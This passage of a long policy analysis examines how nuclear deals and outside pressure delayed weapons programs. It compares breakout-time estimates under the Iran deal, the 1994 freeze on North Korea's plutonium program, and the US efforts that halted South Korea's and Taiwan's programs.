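Critics doubted that Iran would leave its stored centrifuges unused during a breakout. *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*, a 2020 report by Albright and Burkhard for the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, calculated a breakout time for January 2016 of 12.4 months, close to the official figure, if Iran reinstalled only IR-1s. If it also reinstalled its 1,000 IR-2ms, the time fell to seven or eight months. According to the report, US Energy Department officials, and later French officials, privately confirmed that the official estimate left out the IR-2ms.

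FPRI added that nobody had shown that disabling centrifuges worked. North Korea, the only country where governments had tried comparable measures, had reversed many of them faster than expected. Outsiders also did not know how many IR-2m centrifuges Iran had built beyond those it had installed.

Alan Kuperman, a professor at the University of Texas, argued in the New York Times that Iran would surely use its roughly 14,000 spare centrifuges. The Brookings article, whose author had helped write the US fact sheet on the 2013 interim deal, replied that Iran had installed about 5,000 centrifuges in the year to November 2012 and about 6,000 in the next. Even at that pace, Iran could not have reinstalled 13,000 or 14,000 within a year, and inspectors could hardly have missed the attempt.

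The reply also defended the assumption that an IR-1 centrifuge delivers about 1 SWU a year. This matched eight years of observed operation, and Iran had little reason to run its machines below capacity because it wanted to build up a large stock quickly. Kuperman wanted Iran to destroy its spare centrifuges. The reply argued that this would backfire because Iran would then demand factories to replace broken machines, and a legitimate centrifuge industry would make a secret one harder to spot.

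These figures are a better reply to Kuperman than to Albright and Burkhard. At a rate of 5,000 to 6,000 machines a year, Iran could have reinstalled 1,000 IR-2ms in little more than two months, adding as much capacity as 3,000 to 5,000 IR-1s. After Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019, it soon brought back a cascade of IR-2ms. Seven or eight months is therefore the safer estimate of the breakout time under the deal, which was still about three times the earlier figure. If inspectors had needed three months to confirm a violation, other governments would have had four or five months left to act.

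The official estimate also covered only declared sites. Albright and Burkhard estimated that a secret plant with 3,000 IR-2m centrifuges could make enough material for a bomb in about three months if it had enough low-enriched uranium. The deal made that condition hard to meet, because one bomb takes 900 to 1,250 kg of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride and Iran could keep only 300 kg. Starting from natural uranium, the same plant would need five to six months by the ideal formula. The stockpile cap therefore slowed the secret route too, but nobody could determine Iran's real sneak-out time without knowing how many centrifuges, if any, it had hidden.

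FPRI questioned whether extra time had any value. It argued that the United States or Israel would need only a few weeks to bomb the enrichment plants, and that a government that had already begun a dash was unlikely to agree to stop. It also suggested that Iran might fear an immediate strike more than a long international debate. This is a good reason to doubt that diplomacy would succeed during a dash. But a longer breakout time doesn't prevent a quick strike, and it gives a government reluctant to bomb on early, ambiguous evidence some time to check.

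### What would happen after year ten

Obama acknowledged in April 2015 that in years 13 to 15 of the deal Iran might have advanced centrifuges and a breakout time "almost down to zero". In August he gave NPR a milder answer, saying that after 15 years the breakout time would return to roughly its current level, "a matter of months" (TheBlaze, 2015).

The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* estimated that Iran's breakout time would be about 10 weeks from year 13 and less than three weeks in year 16. From the end of year eight, the agreement let Iran build 200 IR-6 and 200 IR-8 centrifuges a year, at first without rotors. The center counted an IR-6 as five IR-1s and an IR-8 as 17, so each year's production equaled 4,400 IR-1s, which would add up to about 35,000 by year 16. By then the cap on Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium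 would also have lapsed, and Iran could have accumulated the 1,800 kg that the center thought a fast breakout required. The center thought a breakout that took less than about four weeks would be too fast to stop, because the deal's dispute procedure took 30 days.

The deal's published text did not specify how fast Iran could install advanced machines after year ten. That schedule was in a confidential plan that the Associated Press obtained in July 2016. Its story, which CBS News carried as *Confidential document eases Iran nuke constraints*, said that breakout time could fall to six months or less in years 11 to 13. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran’s Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016) quoted the plan. Iran would install 2,500 to 3,500 IR-2m or IR-4 centrifuges by the end of year 13, which would raise its capacity from about 5,000 separative work units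 (SWU) a year to about 12,500. The Arms Control Association had written that Iran's capacity would stay the same during those years.

Estimates of breakout time based on the plan still varied widely. The Institute for Science and International Security calculated four months at year 13, while the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Iran's Breakout Time Drops Below Administration Benchmarks* put it at a few weeks or less. Four months is easier to defend because, with the stock still at 300 kg, multiplying capacity by 2.5 reduces breakout time from a year to about five months. Reducing it to a few weeks would require a far larger plant.

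The Bipartisan Policy Center's estimate of 10 weeks also looks too short, since it appears to assume that all the IR-6s and IR-8s built by then would be running. The plan allowed only one full cascade of each, for testing. The center's estimate for year 16 was better supported, because the limits on stock and enrichment level would have ended and Iran had said it meant to expand quickly.

US officials denied any sudden drop in breakout time, and the State Department pointed to the uranium cap that remained until year 15. Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz said the government had promised a one-year minimum only for the first ten years, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran deal add-on will relax nuclear restrictions after Year 10, report says*. The State Department also said that without the deal's limits, Iran could field second-generation centrifuges within months, according to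 The Forward's *State Department Denies ‘Secret Document’ in Iran Deal*.

Critics and defenders largely agreed that the deal would postpone a short breakout time, but disagreed about whether the delay was worthwhile. Obama told NPR that when the delay ended, a future president would have the same options he had and know much more about Iran's program.

### From one year to one week

President Donald Trump announced in May 2018 that the United States was leaving the deal, and he reimposed sanctions. Iran stayed within the limits on its stock and enrichment level for another 14 months. On July 1, 2019, the IAEA found that Iran had 205 kg of enriched uranium, above the deal's limit of 202.8 kg (the uranium content of 300 kg of hexafluoride). A week later it reported that Iran had enriched uranium to 4.5%, also above the limit. The Arms Control Association interpreted these breaches as calibrated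 pressure in response to the American withdrawal, which is consistent with how small they were at first.

Iran's breaches of the deal started small but grew. By February 2020 its stock of enriched uranium was five times the limit and had more than doubled in three months. Iran ended the deal's extra monitoring in February 2021 and began enriching to 60% that April. By June 2025 it had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% and 184.1 kg enriched to up to 20%. One bomb takes about 42 kg of the 60% material, so that material alone was enough for about ten bombs.

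Published estimates of breakout time changed as follows:

| Date | Breakout time | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2013 | 1 to 1.6 months | Albright and Burkhard |
| Mid-2014, under an interim deal | about 2 months | Albright and Burkhard |
| April 2015 | 2 to 3 months | US intelligence, cited by Obama to NPR |
| January 2016 | 12 months | US government |
| January 2016, if Iran reinstalls its IR-2ms | 7 to 8 months | Albright and Burkhard |
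| February 2020 | 3.8 months | Albright and Burkhard |
| March 2022 | as little as 1 week | State Department, cited by the Congressional Research Service |
| Late 2024 | less than 2 weeks for 5 or 6 bombs | Arms Control Association |
| May 2025 | "probably less than one week" | Defense Intelligence Agency, cited by the Congressional Research Service |

The estimates use different methods, so small differences between them mean little. The 2020 figure, for example, is the middle of a range from 3.1 to 4.6 months, because nobody outside Iran knew exactly how enriched part of the stock was. But the fall from many months to about a week is far larger than the differences due to method.

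### What Iran could not give back

Iran could have undone much of this expansion by diluting or exporting the uranium and removing the centrifuges, as CSIS's *Iran’s Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy* noted. But its engineers had learned to enrich to 60% and to run advanced centrifuges in large numbers, and no agreement could take that experience away. State Department officials told the Congressional Research Service that if Iran returned to the deal's original limits, its breakout time would be less than a year.

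*Coming Up Short* estimates that the 2015 limits would give a breakout time of only four to five months with Iran's 2025 capabilities. The same model gave about a year when it assumed that Iran installed two cascades a month and that each new centrifuge delivered 1 SWU a year. In 2025, the figures were about six cascades a month and 6 SWU a year. Even if Iran gave up every centrifuge and all its enriched uranium, the strictest possible limits on both, the breakout time would rise only to six or seven months.

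The calculation assumes that Iran has enough centrifuges in storage, or can make them quickly enough, to keep up that pace. Iran may have been drawing on stored centrifuges in 2025, and outsiders don't know how many it has left or how well its factories work. If it has to build each centrifuge first, the breakout time would be longer. A new agreement could therefore gain time by requiring that stored centrifuges be destroyed and the factories monitored.

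The deal let Iran acquire some of this knowledge. It permitted research on four advanced centrifuge models, but only in small numbers and without accumulating enriched uranium. Under its schedule, Iran would have begun testing groups of up to 30 IR-6s in mid-2024. Instead, by late 2024 it had 15 cascades of them, or about 2,500 machines at the usual cascade size. Iran would probably have mastered the IR-6 eventually under the deal too, but it would have had much less practice by 2025.

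### Whether the collapse counts against the deal

The deal was supposed to keep Iran's breakout time at one year or more for ten years. It did so for about three and a half, from January 2016 to July 2019. In that time Iran gave up nearly all its enriched uranium, inspectors gained a detailed view of its nuclear program, and no one had to decide whether to bomb the program.

Obama had also hoped that Iran's politics might change, though he said the deal did not depend on it. Three and a half years left little time for that. If a state has an illustrative 5% chance of abandoning its nuclear program each year, the chance that it does so is 16% over three and a half years and 40% over ten. Those years did not lead to a stronger agreement either, and by June 2025 no new limits had replaced the ones Iran had stopped observing.

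Breakout time fell to a few weeks by 2022, while Iran was ignoring limits that would otherwise have remained in force for years. The deal's critics had predicted a breakout time that short for about 2031, after the main limits ended, so the fall doesn't prove, as is sometimes claimed, that they were right about the expiry dates. If both sides had kept the deal, Iran would still have been restricted to 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges and 300 kg of low-enriched uranium in June 2025. By the critics' own estimate, its breakout time would then have been at least seven months.

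The US withdrawal from the deal therefore explains most of the collapse in breakout time. Some opponents of the deal, including Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had argued in 2015 that more pressure would produce better terms. The closest test of that view came after 2018, when Iran's program grew under renewed sanctions. The test is imperfect because Washington acted without its negotiating partners, whereas the sanctions before 2015 had broad international support.

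The deal's design is partly responsible. It was an executive agreement that the US Senate never ratified as a treaty. In April 2015, Scott Walker, a possible Republican candidate, was already promising to revoke it on his first day in office. When NPR asked about this, Obama said he was confident that any future president would respect such agreements. The stored centrifuges were another weakness because they helped Iran recover quickly. Less than eight months after the first breach, Iran's breakout time was below four months by Albright and Burkhard's estimates.

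For Iran, however, the stored centrifuges were insurance against a US withdrawal like the one in 2018. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies noted that Iranian officials said in 2016 they were ready to reinstall them quickly if the other side broke its commitments. Destroying the centrifuges would have made the delay harder to reverse, but Iran had long refused to destroy any, and demanding this might have prevented a deal.

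## The 1994 freeze on North Korea's plutonium program

Two decades before the Iran deal, the United States negotiated a freeze on a North Korean program that was much closer to a bomb than Iran's. North Korea was pursuing a plutonium bomb, so its breakout time depended on how much spent fuel it had and how fast it could reprocess that fuel. The freeze lasted eight years, and North Korea tested its first nuclear device about four years after the freeze ended.

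### The crisis of 1993 and 1994

North Korea's first domestically built reactor, at the Yongbyon nuclear complex, began operating in 1986. It was rated at 5 megawatts of electricity, ran on natural uranium, and could make roughly one bomb's worth of plutonium a year. By the early 1990s North Korea was also building a reprocessing plant and two much larger reactors, of 50 and 200 megawatts. It had joined the NPT in 1985 but kept inspectors out of these sites until 1992.

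North Korea then told the IAEA that it had separated about 100 grams of plutonium, all in 1990. Albright (1994) describes in *North Korean Plutonium Production* how inspectors found this was untrue. They wiped the insides of the sealed boxes in which workers had handled fresh plutonium and measured the americium-241, which builds up as plutonium ages. The amounts suggested separate batches in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The mix of plutonium isotopes in the waste also differed from the mix in the declared plutonium, so North Korea had probably reprocessed more fuel than it admitted. The IAEA could not tell whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

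Satellite photographs showed what looked like two camouflaged waste sites, and in February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to them. North Korea responded in March by announcing that it would leave the NPT, then suspended its withdrawal days before it took effect. In spring 1994 it shut down the reactor and began unloading the fuel. Inspectors wanted to take rods from known positions in the core, because measuring them would have shown whether the fuel was the original load from 1986 or a replacement. North Korea refused, and unloaded the rods so fast that by June 2 the IAEA said it could no longer select the ones it needed.

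### The plan to bomb Yongbyon

Ashton Carter, then an assistant secretary of defense, recalled in Harvard Magazine's *The Korean Nuclear Crisis* (2003) that Defense Secretary William Perry ordered a plan to destroy Yongbyon with conventional precision weapons. In an interview for Frontline's *Kim's Nuclear Gamble* (2003), Carter said the planners had studied each building and were confident they could bury the plutonium without spreading radioactive material downwind, and set the program back many years.

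A strike meant to bury the fuel inside the reactor could work only while the fuel was still there. Carter remembered it as still in the reactor in June 1994, but according to Albright's chronology almost all of it was in a storage pond by June 10, so the strike would have had to come several weeks earlier. Bombing Yongbyon also could not reliably destroy any plutonium that North Korea had already separated, because nobody outside the country knew where it was.

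Washington held back mainly because North Korea could retaliate against South Korea. Thousands of North Korean guns were within range of Seoul, the South's capital. The Pentagon expected 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in the first three months of a war, according to *US foresaw a costly victory in war with NKorea in 1994* (Pennington, 2017). US officials had no doubt they would win. But South Korea's defense minister told Perry that April that another war would leave his country "totally wiped out", according to documents released by the National Security Archive (2014).

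Carter told Frontline that the strike would have called North Korea's bluff and was worth the risk. He and Perry had sounded less hopeful a few months earlier. They wrote that they had also prepared to mobilize hundreds of thousands of troops for a war that "probably would have followed", according to Dawn's *Clinton almost attacked N.Korea* (2002). If war was probable, a few years' delay was too small a benefit to justify half a million military casualties.

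### The terms of the Agreed Framework

Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June 1994 to meet North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung. On June 22 President Bill Clinton announced that North Korea would freeze its program while the two governments negotiated. Kim died in July, but the talks continued, and negotiators signed the Agreed Framework on October 21.

The text, which the IAEA circulated as *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994* (1994), tied each side's steps to the other's:

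| Stage | North Korea | United States and its partners |
|---|---|---|
| First three months | Freeze the reactors and related plants under IAEA monitoring | Begin delivering heavy fuel oil |
| During construction of new reactors | Store the spent fuel without reprocessing it | Increase oil deliveries to 500,000 tons a year |
| Before key nuclear parts arrive | Let the IAEA account for all its nuclear material, past and present | Complete a significant portion of the new reactors |
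| On completion, with a target of 2003 | Finish dismantling the old reactors and related plants | Finish light-water reactors totaling about 2,000 megawatts |

Light-water reactors are harder to use for making bomb material than the reactors they were to replace. The two governments also agreed to reduce trade barriers, open offices in each other's capitals and move toward normal relations. Washington was to give formal assurances that it would not threaten or use nuclear weapons against North Korea.

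The order of the steps let North Korea go years without giving up its spent fuel or revealing how much plutonium it had already separated. The text also never mentioned uranium enrichment, and covered it only by committing North Korea to carry out a 1992 declaration with South Korea. That declaration banned enrichment plants but gave the IAEA's inspectors at Yongbyon no way to find one.

### How much plutonium the freeze prevented

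In 1994, analysts had to estimate two stocks of plutonium. The smaller was whatever North Korea had already separated, probably from fuel it removed during a 70-day reactor shutdown in 1989. The State Department estimated this stock at 6 to 8 kg, and the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated it at 8 to 9 kg, according to NRDC's *North Korea's Nuclear Program*. Albright's estimate was 6 to 13 kg, enough for one or perhaps two bombs. The larger stock was in the fuel unloaded in 1994. Albright estimated that this fuel held 25 kg, give or take 8 kg, which was enough for four or five bombs. The reprocessing plant might have separated it in as little as three and a half months.

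Albright calculated future production with a simple formula for reactors of this type:

plutonium per year (kg) = P × C × 365 × 0.0009

P is the reactor's heat output in megawatts, and C is the fraction of the year it runs at full power. The small reactor produced about 25 megawatts of heat, so at C = 0.6 it would make about 5 kg of plutonium a year. The 50-megawatt reactor would produce about 200 megawatts of heat and make about 40 kg.

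The table shows the plutonium North Korea could have accumulated by the end of 2002 without the freeze, including the 25 kg in the 1994 fuel but not the earlier plutonium. The second row changes Albright's starting date for the 50-megawatt reactor from 1997 to 2000. The other rows use his projections, and the number of bombs is calculated at 5 kg each, the figure he used.

| Reactors running | Plutonium by end of 2002 | Bombs' worth |
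|---|---|---|
| Small reactor only | 65 kg | 13 |
| Small reactor, and 50-megawatt reactor from 2000 | 145 kg | 29 |
| Small reactor, and 50-megawatt reactor from 1997 | 265 kg | 53 |
| All three | 625 kg | 53, plus 360 kg of lower-grade plutonium |

Ashton Carter's estimate of "several tens" of weapons by early 2003 corresponds to the middle rows. It depends on North Korea finishing the 50-megawatt reactor during a decade in which it lost its Soviet-bloc aid and suffered a series of natural disasters. Even in the first row, which is the cautious estimate, the freeze prevented the production of 40 kg of plutonium and kept another 25 kg in spent fuel.

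North Korea recovered the 25 kg quickly once the freeze ended. Squassoni (2005), in *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons*, reported that the country might have reprocessed all 8,000 sealed rods, enough for six or eight weapons. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited North Korea every year from 2004 to 2010. Hecker (2010), *Lessons learned from the North Korean nuclear crises*, estimated that the country had produced 40 to 60 kg of plutonium in total, including what it made before 1994, and had four to eight simple bombs. About half of that plutonium was in the storage pond during the freeze.

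North Korea never completed the two larger reactors, and corrosion during the freeze left its fuel factory only partly usable. This part of the delay therefore outlasted the agreement, whereas Iran could reinstall its stored centrifuges. Hecker thought an unchecked North Korean program could have produced a hundred or more weapons by 2010.

### How the agreement collapsed

The United States fell behind almost from the start. According to Hecker, many members of Congress thought the deal rewarded bad behavior, and Congress failed to fund key parts of it. The reactor project was also late because its legal arrangements proved harder than expected. The delays mattered more because the two governments wanted different things from the accord. Washington wanted to stop a weapons program, while North Korea, in the view of two Americans who knew its officials well, cared most about the promise of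 normal relations.

North Korea kept developing missiles, which the agreement did not cover, and in 1998 it fired a long-range rocket over Japan. Clinton asked Perry, who had left office, to review American policy. North Korea suspended its long-range launches in 1999, and in October 2000 the two governments declared that neither had hostile intent toward the other. President George W. Bush took office three months later with a team that strongly opposed the Agreed Framework.

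In 2002 US intelligence concluded that North Korea had started a centrifuge program about two years earlier. The country was reportedly building a plant that could produce enough uranium for two or more bombs a year, perhaps by the middle of the decade. According to the Arms Control Association, hard-liners in the Bush administration seized on a new intelligence estimate before the first direct talks with North Korea. James Kelly, an assistant secretary of state, took the accusation to Pyongyang that October. He was the first senior American official to negotiate with North Korea since Bush's inauguration, according to an account published by the Center for American Progress. Reports at the time said North Korea had admitted to the program, but it then denied having one, despite what Hecker calls overwhelming evidence.

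After Washington suspended the oil shipments, North Korea announced that it would restart Yongbyon, citing the stalled reactors and the coming winter (PBS, 2002). It expelled the inspectors and in 2003 became the first country to withdraw from the NPT. In a September 2005 statement from six-nation talks, North Korea agreed to disarm. The United States imposed financial sanctions at about the same time. North Korea treated them as a breach and carried out its first nuclear test in October 2006. Its yield was slightly below 1 kiloton, a small fraction of the Nagasaki bomb's, but a second test in 2009 was more successful.

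### Whether Washington should have kept the freeze

Hecker and Serbin, in *Hinge Points*, blame a series of bad American decisions. They argue that North Korea pursued both diplomacy and weapons in case either failed, while Washington kept demanding that it choose one. The Berggruen Institute's *We Are Teetering on the Edge of a Hinge Point* describes how limited North Korea's program was when Washington put the freeze at risk in October 2002, with no nuclear weapons, less than a few kilograms of separated plutonium, probably no highly enriched uranium and only a rudimentary centrifuge program. On this view, the Bush administration should have corrected the agreement's faults and kept the freeze.

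Henry Sokolski of the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center took the opposite view in *A Nuclear Dilemma* (Los Angeles Times, January 2003). He argued that North Korea never meant to let inspectors find out what had happened to its earlier plutonium, which he believed was already in bombs. In his view, those inspections should have begun by May 2002, and the deal broke down because North Korea realized that Bush, unlike Clinton, would insist on them. If he was right, the United States had been supplying oil to a government that was hiding one bomb program and starting another.

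The uranium program is the best evidence for Sokolski's view. Hecker wrote in early 2010 that North Korea had never enriched uranium on an industrial scale, and later that year his hosts surprised him by showing him a modern centrifuge plant. In *North Korea Hinge Points*, Hecker and Serbin (2021) estimated that by December 2020 the country had 650 to 900 kg of highly enriched uranium, a figure they called highly uncertain, and 25 to 48 kg of plutonium. By the IAEA's measures, that is enough uranium for about 23 to 32 bombs and enough plutonium for three to six. Most of North Korea's bomb material therefore comes from uranium enrichment, which the freeze left unmonitored.

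His argument about the inspections is weaker. The agreement set no date for them and tied them to progress on the reactors, which were late largely for reasons on the American side. The start of the uranium program also fits both accounts. North Korea may always have planned to cheat, or it may have begun to hedge when it didn't get the reactors and relations it had been promised. Outsiders don't have enough evidence to tell which is true.

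Even a government convinced that North Korea was cheating had reason to keep the plutonium frozen. The sealed fuel could yield several bombs within months, while the centrifuge plant was years from producing one. Ending the freeze let North Korea use the plutonium and did not stop its centrifuge program. It also removed the inspectors, and no strike or new agreement followed. The strongest case for ending the freeze would have been a plan to stop both programs, but Washington was preparing to invade Iraq and had no workable plan.

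The arsenal has grown steadily since:

| Date | Estimated weapons | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | none | Hecker and Serbin |
| 2008 | 4 to 6 | Hecker and Serbin |
| 2016 | about 25 | Hecker and Serbin |
| 2020 | about 45 | Hecker and Serbin |
| January 2026 | about 60 | Kristensen and Korda |

The figures up to 2020 are for bombs that North Korea had enough material to make. Kristensen and Korda (2026) instead count assembled warheads in *World nuclear forces*, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearly survey. They estimate that North Korea has enough material for at least 90 warheads and expect the stockpile to keep growing. North Korea's sixth test, in 2017, had a yield of 200 to 250 kilotons and was probably of a hydrogen bomb.

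### What the eight years could have been used for

Shipping the spent fuel abroad would have been the most valuable step. The small reactor would have needed four or five years to replace the 25 kg of plutonium in that fuel, and it ran for only about three years between 2003 and 2010. Without the fuel, North Korea's arsenal in 2010 would have been roughly half as large. But the fuel was also North Korea's best protection if the United States failed to keep its side of the agreement, so it would probably have demanded a lot in return for giving the fuel up early.

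For at least half of the freeze's eight years, no senior US official was working on what would follow it. Ashton Carter told Frontline that the relief in 1994 was so great that the United States "had fallen asleep" on North Korea until the rocket launch of 1998. Perry's review led to serious talks, but the highest-level meetings took place in Clinton's last months in office, and Kelly did not visit until more than 20 months into the Bush administration.

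The United States could also use the delay to wait for the government to fall. If a program has a 5% chance of being reversed each year, the illustrative rate used earlier, an eight-year delay has about a one-in-three chance of ending it. North Korea's government seemed more likely to fall than most, since its founder was dead and its economy was in ruins. But Perry's team found no signs that it might collapse or that outsiders could bring it down, and advised Clinton to deal with the government as it was.

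Building the reactors on time would have tested North Korea's intentions. The agreement required North Korea to let the IAEA examine its nuclear history before it received the key nuclear parts. If it had refused, that would have supported Sokolski's view while the fuel was still under seal and inspectors were still at Yongbyon. Construction was so late that North Korea never had to choose between revealing its past nuclear work and giving up the reactors.

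## South Korea, Taiwan and Libya gave up their programs after long delays

South Korea, Taiwan and Libya gave up stalled nuclear weapons programs. Supporters of delay can cite them as states that ran out of time, money or desire before they had a weapon. South Africa also gave up the bomb, but only after building six, which it dismantled around 1990. North Korea's government, by contrast, remained interested in a bomb through an eight-year freeze.

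### The French plant that South Korea never got

Park Chung-hee, the general who ruled South Korea in the 1960s and 1970s, began to doubt American protection in 1970, when President Richard Nixon decided to withdraw 20,000 of the 63,000 US troops there. In late 1974 Park authorized a secret nuclear weapons program, Project 890. *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr 2017), a collection of declassified documents, includes a report to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger that Park had told Korean journalists he wanted bombs by 1977. US analysts thought 1980 more likely, and a January 1975 study estimated that it could take up to ten years.

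South Korea had reactors on order but no way to separate plutonium, so in April 1975 it signed a contract with a French company, Saint-Gobain Techniques Nouvelles, for a small reprocessing plant. South Korean officials called the plant a training laboratory. American officials calculated that it could separate 20 kg of plutonium in a year of uninterrupted operation, or two and a half significant quantities. South Korea's ambassador in Washington conceded that this point was "devastating".

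The United States and Canada both used nuclear supplies to put pressure on South Korea. The United States claimed a veto over the reprocessing of fuel from American-built reactors, which South Korea accepted. US officials also warned that the reprocessing plant would endanger an Export-Import Bank loan for South Korea's second American-built power reactor. *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*, by White House staff members Lodal and Elliott, sets out this form of leverage. Canada withheld a research reactor of the type that had made the plutonium for India's 1974 nuclear test, and it refused to sell a power reactor until South Korea ratified the NPT.

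South Korea ratified the treaty in the spring of 1975, but its government did not regard this as the end of its military program, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2017). That autumn it twice refused to cancel the French plant, and complained that Japan was buying a much larger one. Kissinger's advisers saw "an element of bluff" in the refusals and recommended more pressure, according to a memo published by the National Security Archive. As a fallback, they proposed a moratorium on the plant, which would let Park back down without embarrassment while "buying us time" to discuss South Korea's energy needs.

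France gave way before South Korea did. *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers* (Choi and Lee, 2024) describes a split between President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, who wanted American help with missiles and computers, and officials at the French atomic energy commission, who wanted to keep exporting. Giscard could not easily cancel a signed contract under American pressure, so he withheld approval and asked Washington to make Seoul cancel it. In December 1975 the company told a Korean official that Giscard doubted the plant's purpose was purely peaceful. Seoul dropped the contract the next month.

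Choi and Lee conclude that South Korea gave in once it saw that France would not deliver. Other scholars put more weight on American security guarantees or on South Korea's dependence on foreign markets, and some argue that Park had mainly been using the program as a bargaining chip. If so, the program lost much of its bargaining value when France backed out, which fits well with Choi and Lee's conclusion.

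### Five years between the cancellation and the end

Kissinger agreed with Canada's foreign minister that the allies had dealt Seoul's plans a "knockout blow", according to the History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*. But Park kept Project 890 going until December 1976. *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* (Hayes and Moon, 2011) uses a 1978 CIA report to explain why he then suspended it. American officials had told him that the program threatened the alliance and his civil reactors. The United States had also reassured him by responding more strongly than he expected after North Korean soldiers killed two Americans at the border in August 1976. It sent warships and flew B-52 bombers on daily practice runs.

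The project was also going badly. Its warhead group had about fifty scientists and technicians and, according to the CIA, suffered from "internal squabbling and technical incompetence". The defense agency in charge exaggerated its abilities to win a larger budget. Nobody had written a study of the pros and cons of having nuclear weapons. South Korea therefore caused some of the delay itself, and Park had less to lose by stopping.

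Park Chung Hee's reason for wanting a bomb returned almost immediately. In January 1977 President Jimmy Carter ordered a plan to remove American nuclear weapons and an infantry division from South Korea. South Korean engineers resumed work on a long-range missile that September, and other researchers continued experiments with high explosives that would be useful in a later weapons program. In June 1978 the CIA found no sign of current work on weapon design, enrichment or reprocessing, but warned that the permitted research was still taking South Korea part of the way to a bomb.

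The lack of the French plant mattered most at this point. If it had been finished, Park could have answered Carter's withdrawal plan by starting to separate plutonium. Instead, South Korea would have had to design and build its own plant, then divert spent fuel at a high risk of detection. The danger of an American withdrawal passed before it could do either. The United States and South Korea set up a joint military command in 1978, which meant American forces would be involved in any war from the start, and Carter abandoned the withdrawal in 1979 after about 1,500 troops had left.

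In October 1979 the head of South Korea's intelligence agency shot Park dead. General Chun Doo-hwan took power in a coup and badly wanted recognition from the new Reagan administration. According to Hayes and Moon, Chun cut back the nuclear research institute in 1981 and scrapped what remained of the weapons and missile programs. *South Korea and Nuclear Weapons* (Han, 2020) dates the closure of the weapons institutes to 1982.

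The delay kept South Korea from building a bomb during the years when its leader most wanted one, but it did not change Park's mind. In July 1975 two White House aides warned Kissinger that even if the French deal collapsed, "the basic incentives for ROK nuclear weapons development will remain", and Park's later conduct proved them right. The delay probably also made Chun's choice easier, because closing a few laboratories was a much smaller concession than surrendering plutonium or a working weapon.

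South Korea still has the skills to build nuclear weapons. A Korean newspaper estimated in 2016 that the country could do so in a year and a half, and Seoul is again discussing its wish for enrichment and reprocessing with Washington, according to the ROK-US Policy Brief's *Operationalizing U.S.–ROK Nuclear Cooperation* (2026).

### Why the United States had to stop Taiwan more than once

Taiwan wanted to match China, which had tested its first bomb in 1964. It bought a research reactor from Canada that could make enough plutonium for two weapons a year, but it too needed a reprocessing plant to extract it. *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) includes a 1972 US intelligence estimate that Taiwan intended to develop the ability to make and test a device, but would probably stop short of doing so. The analysts did not expect a deliverable weapon before 1978.

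Washington was trying to improve relations with Beijing and had every reason to prevent a Taiwanese bomb. Its officials confronted Taiwan repeatedly:

| Year | What US officials learned | What Taiwan agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | Taiwan was discussing a reprocessing plant with Belgian and French companies | Drop the idea of buying one |
| 1976 | Its nuclear institute was still secretly seeking reprocessing technology | Do no reprocessing |
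| 1977 | The institute had contacted a Dutch firm, and its research suited weapons better than power | Suspend the reactor, close a laboratory that could separate plutonium, and redirect the research |
| 1978 | A military institute might be running a secret enrichment program | State that it had no intention of developing nuclear weapons |
| 1988 | Taiwan was building a secret plant to separate plutonium | Stop construction and shut down the reactor |

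Taiwan kept its September 1976 promise for about four months. In 1978 its leader, Chiang Ching-kuo, complained that the United States treated Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate". He accepted this treatment because Taiwan relied on the United States for security and reactor fuel. American experts could therefore inspect Taiwan's laboratories and tell its scientists what to work on.

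In 1979 the United States moved its embassy to Beijing and announced the end of its defense treaty with Taiwan. At a defense symposium around that time, a senior Taiwanese official argued for developing nuclear weapons because "we need not keep the promise strictly and suffer". Others at the meeting opposed him. An American inspection team found nothing suspicious that May.

By the mid-1980s Taiwan's military was preparing again. In 1985 General Hau Pei-tsun ordered the nuclear institute to become able to produce weapons within three to six months, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Weapons Program*. The military chose that period because it thought Taiwan could hold out only that long against a Chinese attack. According to The Diplomat's *Taiwan's 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability* (2019), the government wanted to be able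 to build a device before Beijing or Washington could stop it, but had not decided to build one. Taiwan was in effect setting itself a target time for breakout and weaponization combined, as American negotiators later set a target breakout time for Iran.

The plan failed largely because Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of the nuclear institute, was a CIA informant. He met CIA officers every two or three months near a night market in Taipei, mostly to report on what the government was buying for its weapons research and what officials said in meetings, according to the Taipei Times' *Defector reveals mini-nuke project against China*. In January 1988 the CIA gave him a new passport and flew him to Seattle by way of Hong Kong. He later told Focus Taiwan that he had feared ambitious politicians might use the weapons.

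Chiang died that month, and American officials took their demands to his successor, Lee Teng-hui. Taiwan halted the secret plant and closed the reactor. Fifty trucks then filled the reprocessing plant with concrete, using most of the island's production for the day.

The earlier interventions had made this one easier. In the 1970s the United States had demanded the return of plutonium it had supplied and begun arranging to remove the reactor's spent fuel, whereas North Korea's frozen fuel never left the country. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed* argues that such constraints on Taiwan "proved essential" when it tried again. Taiwan had separated no plutonium at the new facility by the time Americans inspected it.

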